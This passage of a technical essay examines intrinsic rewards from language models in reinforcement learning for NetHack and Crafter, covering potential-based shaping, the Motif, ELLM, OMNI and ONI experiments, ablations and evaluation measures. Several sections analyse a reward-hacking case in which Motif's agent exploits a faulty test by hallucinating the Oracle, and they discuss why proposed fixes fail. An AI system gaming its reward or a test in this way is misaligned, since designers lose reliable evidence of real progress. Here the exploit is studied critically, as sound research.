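The best-known way to add a reward without changing the task is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number representing how promising it is. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the extra reward

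*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains reward by moving to a more promising state and loses it by moving back.

Suppose Φ is 2 when a door is open and 0 when it is closed, and γ is 0.99. Opening the door earns 0.99 × 2 − 0 = 1.98. Closing it on the next step earns 0.99 × 0 − 2 = −2, or −1.98 after discounting. The agent gains nothing by opening and closing the door repeatedly, so it doesn't need a separate rule against this.

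*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general result: a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_(T−1))]

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next one, which leaves

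γ^TΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent doesn't control that state, so the extra reward changes every policy's return by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Motif's agent keeps the reward it earns for an event whatever happens next, so the reward doesn't have this form. Using the reward model's score for each message as the potential wouldn't work well, because the potential would fall when a message such as "The door opens." disappears on the next step, cancelling the reward. A useful potential would have to depend on something that lasts, such as which doors are open or how deep the hero has gone.

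Later work extended the method to intrinsic rewards that depend on more than the current state. Motif's reward is one example, since it also depends on how often each message has appeared. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) and its extension, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), present ways to convert any intrinsic reward into a form that preserves the optimal policies of an episodic task. In experiments, the converted rewards prevented agents from exploiting the intrinsic reward and sometimes sped up training.

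A simple way to get the same guarantee is to give the agent intrinsic reward during the episode and subtract it at the end, so that its discounted total is zero for every policy. But the amount subtracted has to grow with the delay to offset discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling one unit of reward from 1,000 steps earlier requires a penalty of about 23,000, which would make learning very unstable in a game as long as NetHack. Subtracting each reward after only 100 steps would reduce the penalty to about 2.7 per unit, but it would also give the agent less time to benefit from the guidance.

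None of these versions would remove the Oracle exploit. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the task reward, and the faulty test rewards a hallucinated Oracle the same as a real one. In the invented example, the returns without the intrinsic reward are 0 for ordinary play, 25 for the honest policy and 150 for hallucination, so hallucination still has the highest return. The guarantee also applies only to optimal policies. NetHack agents are far from optimal, and different shaping rewards could still lead them to different strategies.

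### Fading the bonus and adding constraints

A designer could also gradually reduce the intrinsic weight to zero during training. The agent would use the language model's guidance while learning basic skills, then optimize only the task reward. This could help when the intrinsic reward distracts a skilled agent from its goal. But on the Oracle task, the task reward would still favour hallucination, and the agent would lose the small incentive that the intrinsic reward gave it to do something else.

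Fading the bonus too quickly could also make the agent lose useful skills, as ELLM's agents often did when fine-tuning replaced their intrinsic reward with a new task's reward. A slower fade might reduce this problem, but the agent would still need to start earning task reward before the bonus disappeared.

The designer could also replace the fixed weights with a constraint. For example, the agent could maximize the task reward while keeping its average intrinsic reward above a set level. A common method raises the intrinsic weight when the agent falls below that level and lowers it when the agent is above it. The designer would not have to search for a weight by hand, but would still have to choose the level.

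A constraint on the average might not stop the exploit. Suppose the agent in the invented example has to earn an average of at least 150 intrinsic units per episode. Hallucinating earns only 100, but the agent could hallucinate in half its episodes and play normally in the rest. It would average 150 units and pass the test 15% of the time, three times as often as the honest policy. Forbidding the agent from passing the test while hallucinating would work, but this is the same correction as in "oracle-sober", and the designer has to know about the exploit first.

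"Oracle-sober" blocks only the exploit that Klissarov and colleagues found. A better test would use the game's internal record of which character is next to the hero, so that a false appearance could not trigger it. The designer could also record other facts that must be true of a real success. On the Oracle task, the dungeon level would have been enough, since the Oracle is never on the first level.

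## Judging whether the language model caused the gain

An agent can pass a sound test for reasons other than the language model's judgments. Systems like Motif and ELLM also include captions, a limit on repeated rewards, and any knowledge the researchers wrote into the prompt or built into the game. A comparison with an agent trained only on the task reward measures the combined effect of the judgments and these other components. Separating their effects requires further experiments, some of which the researchers ran.

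### Knowledge from other sources

The recorded games and the prompt both helped Motif's labelling model. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to raise the score in ten separate runs and saved 100 games after every 100 million steps, which gave about 10,000 games by players of varying strength. The reward model learned only about events in these games, and many of the players had learned from the score to fight and go downstairs. The default prompt's hint about raising the score favoured the same kinds of event.

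Agents trained on Motif's reward alone scored higher than agents trained on the game score itself, but this finding needs qualifying because both the recordings and the prompt contained information about the score. Agents still did well when the zero-knowledge prompt removed the hint, but Llama 2 was labelling the same 500,000 pairs from the same recorded games.

ONI removed the recordings but kept the hint, and the prompt for two of its versions also contains labelled examples. Neither paper reports a test that removes both the hint and the recordings, which would show more clearly what the language model contributes by itself.

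ELLM's prompt for Crafter included seven example goals, such as "chop tree" and "drink water". Du and colleagues report that six of the ten good goals for which agents earned reward were among these examples. All seven correspond to achievements in the game, and ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode. Codex may therefore have added less than the results suggest. But it still had to choose goals that suited the scene, and the agents learned to place crafting tables, which was not among the examples.

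The second prompt, with only two example goals, led to about the same performance in pretraining, which is evidence that ELLM didn't depend on copying the examples. But that prompt also said that the game was like Minecraft and told the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft, so it replaced one kind of help with another. A more direct test, which Du and colleagues didn't include in their comparisons, would reward the seven example goals from a fixed list, once each per episode, without a language model.

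The main experiments controlled for the captions by giving the novelty-based agents the same text descriptions of the scene that the ELLM agents received. The text improved every method, so access to it can't explain ELLM's lead.

In OMNI's Crafter experiment, Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were boring and showed GPT-3 examples of their decisions. Agents trained with and without GPT-3's filter otherwise had the same curriculum, rewards and game, so the filter clearly caused the improvement. But the researchers also determined how much the filter could help by choosing how many boring tasks to include. If the agent is progressing equally on all tasks, filtering out 90 boring ones can increase practice on the 15 interesting ones sevenfold, but filtering out only 15 can at most double it.

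### Changes to the game

A change that applies to every method may still favour one of them. Du and colleagues made Crafter easier by increasing the damage the player does to enemies and reducing the wood needed for a table from two pieces to one. They also made it harder by increasing the number of actions from 17 to 260, most of them useless.

The ELLM paper reran pretraining without the simplifications that made fighting and crafting easier, using three seeds per method. Performance changed only slightly for most methods, and their ranking stayed the same. The simplifications therefore don't explain why ELLM did better than the novelty bonuses.

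The extra actions need separate consideration because Du and colleagues don't list them among the simplifications that the rerun reversed. A language model's common sense should help less when there are fewer nonsensical actions to rule out. ELLM's lead over PPO is uncertain in Craftax-Classic, which keeps Crafter's original rules. That result fits this expectation, although ELLM queried its language model less often there.

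Zhang and colleagues removed survival from Crafter, along with the actions for sleeping and planting. This made it reasonable to treat repetition as boring. In the full game, a filter that discouraged the agent from practicing repeated drinking could do harm.

In NetHack, ONI's agents had more actions available than Motif's, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. But Zheng and colleagues reran Motif in their own version of the game, so their comparison of ONI with Motif is still fair.

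### Simpler rewards

Motif might work just because its reward is based on messages, regardless of their content. To test this, Klissarov and colleagues gave every message a value of 1 and kept the episodic count. The agent received 1 for the first appearance of a message and 1/8 for the second, whether it had found a staircase or walked into a wall. They also tested E3B and NovelD, two novelty bonuses that depend on what the agent has already seen in the episode, with six weights for each.

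They found none of these methods competitive with Motif. On the score task, the novelty bonuses did not significantly improve on training with the score alone. None of the alternatives made meaningful progress on the Oracle task, but Motif's success there came mostly from the faulty test, so the score task is better evidence that the content of Llama 2's judgments mattered.

Motif could still outperform this control just because it is more selective. It gives no reward for about half of the messages, while the control rewards them all. Shuffling Motif's rewards among the messages at random would keep the same range of values but break the link between each reward and its message. If agents did much worse with the shuffled rewards, selectivity alone could not explain Motif's success.

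The simplified ELLM of Zheng and colleagues is a stronger competitor because it nearly matched Motif on the standard tasks without a large language model. Its goal was the sentence that Motif's prompt uses as a hint, and a message such as "You kill the newt!" is similar to that sentence because of its words. For early NetHack, then, one human-written sentence and a table of word meanings can replace most of what Llama provides.

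But the simplified ELLM couldn't distinguish between the opposite gold and combat goals. It also needs somebody to write the goal, so in the zero-knowledge experiment it would have had nothing to compare messages with. The large language model's contribution is clearest in these two experiments.

The methods also perform differently on harder tasks. In the MaestroMotif paper, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues trained agents on rewards from Motif's comparisons and on rewards from text similarity, using a description of each task. They also had a Llama model choose every action. The last two rows of the table show average numbers instead of success rates.

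| Task | Reward from comparisons | Reward from text similarity | Llama chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 9% (±2.3) | 3% (±0.1) | 0.1% |
| Reach Delphi | 2% (±0.7) | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions with shopkeepers | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Items checked for curses | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The reward based on comparisons did better than the one based on text similarity, but neither did well. MaestroMotif outperformed both by much more than the difference between them, so dividing the game into skills mattered more than the choice between these two rewards.

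In OMNI, too, the embedding filter did clearly worse than GPT-3 only on compound tasks. In both systems, the simpler method was good enough except when the answer depended on how the words combined.

Another way to test the language model's contribution is to replace it with a worse model. Du and colleagues got worse results in early experiments with smaller GPT-3 models. This result and Motif's results with Llama 2 are what one would expect if the quality of the judgments matters, though the size of Llama 3.1 made no clear difference.

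### The recorded games

Motif's results could also depend on what its recorded games contain. Besides removing the highest-scoring games, Klissarov and colleagues reduced the variety of the data by removing observations from the lowest- and highest-scoring games. They dropped every pair that included a removed observation, so the number of pairs fell quickly. The table gives estimates of how many of the 500,000 pairs remained, assuming the two observations in each pair were drawn independently.

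| Removed from each end | Observations left | Pairs left (estimate) | Agent's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 405,000 | At most a small drop |
| 15% | 70% | 245,000 | At most a small drop |
| 25% | 50% | 125,000 | At most a small drop |
| 35% | 30% | 45,000 | Collapsed |

Motif therefore doesn't need either the best or the worst games. The collapse in the last row is harder to explain, because the dataset became both less varied and much smaller. Training on 45,000 pairs drawn at random from all the games would separate the effect of size from that of variety.

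ONI's classifier did about as well with 1% of its labels, roughly 8,000 by the end of training, as with all of them. This suggests that a few thousand labels can be enough if they cover the events that the agent meets, so lack of variety is the more likely cause of Motif's collapse. The two systems are only loosely comparable, because ONI uses a newer model and labels single messages, and such labels are easier to learn from than comparisons of two messages.

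None of these cuts removed the influence of the score, because even the weakest games came from agents that were learning to raise it. No version of the data came from random play. ONI is better evidence on this point because it matched Motif on the staircase tasks without using any games played for the score.

### Whether the measure reflects progress

The controls so far show what caused an improvement in some measure, but the measure may not reflect good play. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues used MaestroMotif's tasks to test agents that several earlier methods had trained to maximize the score. These agents, even those that had learned by imitating an expert, collected many points but rarely reached the places the tasks required, traded with shopkeepers or used altars. The researchers chose the tasks themselves, but drew on what NetHack's players consider important.

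A few lucky games can also raise an agent's average score without any change in how it usually plays. Klissarov and colleagues found that a few of their recorded games had very high scores because the dungeon happened to be favourable. Researchers should therefore report the median as well as the average.

BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games, uses a different measure for NetHack. According to Epoch AI, it depends on the highest dungeon and experience levels the player reaches. Curves based on human games convert these levels into a percentage. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* reports this measure alongside the score, and notes that progress in NetHack isn't linear, since players return to earlier levels and explore side branches.

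An agent can no longer raise this measure indefinitely by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters. But it may still raise it by rushing downstairs, as Motif's score-trained agents did before they died. Several measures together are harder to raise by accident. Zheng and colleagues' four measures (experience level, dungeon level, gold and area explored) would reveal an agent that descends quickly without learning to fight.

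Success rates need the same caution, because the hallucinated Oracle came to light only when people watched the agents play. Watching a few successful episodes from every training run is worthwhile because different runs may have learned different strategies, and it takes little time compared with the training.

### Language models that play the game themselves

When Motif appeared, using a language model to choose the actions in NetHack was not a serious alternative. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers now give them better tools. BALROG's leaderboard page describes models as struggling with NetHack, especially when given images, but much stronger models have appeared since the benchmark was introduced.

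*PRO-LONG* (2026) gives frontier models a log of earlier play that they can consult through code. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, this raised the results of GPT 5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points. In NetHack, it compares its system with BALROG's standard agent, which sees only the last 16 observations and has no tools, and with Glyphbox, which has commands for pathfinding and automatic exploration. As with Motif, it is therefore hard to tell how much of a NetHack result comes from the language model, because the tools may account for much of it.

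*PRO-LONG* recommends reporting the best of several runs because outcomes vary so much between them. This raises the reported success rate, since a player that succeeds in 10% of its games will succeed at least once in five games 41% of the time. A best-of-several result therefore can't be compared with an average success rate like Motif's.

BALROG scores Crafter by the percentage of milestones the player achieves. Wizwand's *Sequential environment decision making on Crafter BALROG protocol*, a page that collects published results, lists 25.5% for Llama 3.1 8B playing by itself and 37.9% for the same model with MAGE, a method from May 2026 that uses a larger Claude model as a teacher. If the milestones are the game's 22 achievements, these scores are about 5.6 and 8.3 achievements.

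ELLM's agents unlocked about 6 achievements after millions of steps of practice, though in a modified game. A small language model that has never trained on Crafter may therefore do about as well. The BALROG figures are not comparable with the 33.8% that Qi and colleagues reported for SGRL, which is Hafner's geometric mean.

Trained agents still clearly outscored a language model on at least one harder task in early 2026. Wizwand's *Dungeon on Craftax* lists scores of 10.6 for a language model that reasons before each action, 38.2 for PPO agents trained specifically for the task and 87.4 for the CODE-SHARP system. The entries used different evaluation protocols, and a newer language model might do much better.

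A language model can also be the agent that reinforcement learning trains. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, gave such agents an intrinsic reward that involves no judgment at all. The agent loses a fixed amount whenever it receives an observation that it has already seen in the episode:

reward = task reward − λγ if the observation is a repeat, and the task reward alone otherwise.

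γ is the size of the penalty and λ is its weight. The method was tested on household tasks described in text and on a simulated online shop, where agents often got stuck repeating an impossible action. A failed action usually produces the same error message each time, so the agent is penalized for every failure after the first. Success rates were higher than those of recent methods, and agents took fewer invalid and repeated actions.

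This suggests why such agents may need less from an intrinsic reward. A small network trained from scratch has to learn from the reward that doors are worth opening. A language model has probably learned this already, so the reward only has to stop it from going in circles. Comparing observations exactly would not work on NetHack's full screen, which almost never repeats.

### Exploring by search

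The tree search of Mhammedi and Cohan avoids training on an intrinsic reward in another way. It runs a group of copies of the game, 32 in some experiments, and works as follows:

1. Each copy plays a short series of random actions, between 3 and 20 steps long.
2. The program picks the surviving copy with the most task reward. If several are equal, it picks the one whose state is least familiar according to RND.
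3. Copies in which the player died restart from the chosen copy's saved state.
4. If the player died in every copy, they all go back to earlier saved states and try again.

A policy is trained only after the search, by a separate algorithm that uses the successful paths. The agent starts near the end of a path, and the starting point moves back as it improves. The resulting policies set records on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture among methods that use no game-specific knowledge.

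Mhammedi and Cohan tested Atari games and simulated robots, not NetHack or Crafter. NetHack would be harder because each game has a new dungeon, so a path through one is of little use in the next. The search would have to succeed in many dungeons before a policy could learn anything general. The search also relies on novelty to choose between states with equal reward, and most of what is new in NetHack is useless.

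The method works with any measure of uncertainty, so a designer could try replacing RND with a language model's judgments. The judgments would guide the search without becoming a reward that a policy learns to exploit, although the search could still favour states that the language model overrates.

### Cost, speed and control

Rewarding a small agent is still much faster than having a frontier model play. ONI plays and trains at about 30,000 steps per second across 480 games, or roughly 60 steps per second in each, so a game of 10,000 steps takes less than three minutes. If a frontier model needed five seconds for each action, the same game would take 14 hours. With commands like Glyphbox's, it would take about 40 minutes if each command covered 20 steps.

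ONI's compute advantage over Motif depends on the number of games. An ONI agent takes about 40 GPU-hours to train, with one GPU for the agent and another for the labelling model. Motif needs much more compute the first time. At its reported speeds, the ten runs that supplied the recorded games would take about 140 GPU-hours and labelling all 500,000 pairs another 360, before the agent's own 28 hours of training. Zheng and colleagues count only one billion extra steps for Motif's recordings, but ten runs of that length make ten billion. Later agents can reuse the recordings, and also the labels if the prompt stays the same.

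Someone who wants to see a few games played can avoid these costs by having a language model play them directly. But a small agent is far cheaper to run for millions of games, or for a character that has to react many times per second.

The two approaches are more evenly matched on control. A designer can rank messages by their reward before training the agent and spot a bad preference, such as one for attacking the pet. But changing the agent's goal usually means training it again, and the finished policy is a network that doesn't output reasons for its choices. When a language model plays the game directly, the designer can give it a new instruction mid-game. MaestroMotif has some of the advantages of both, but a task that needs a new skill still requires a new reward and more training.
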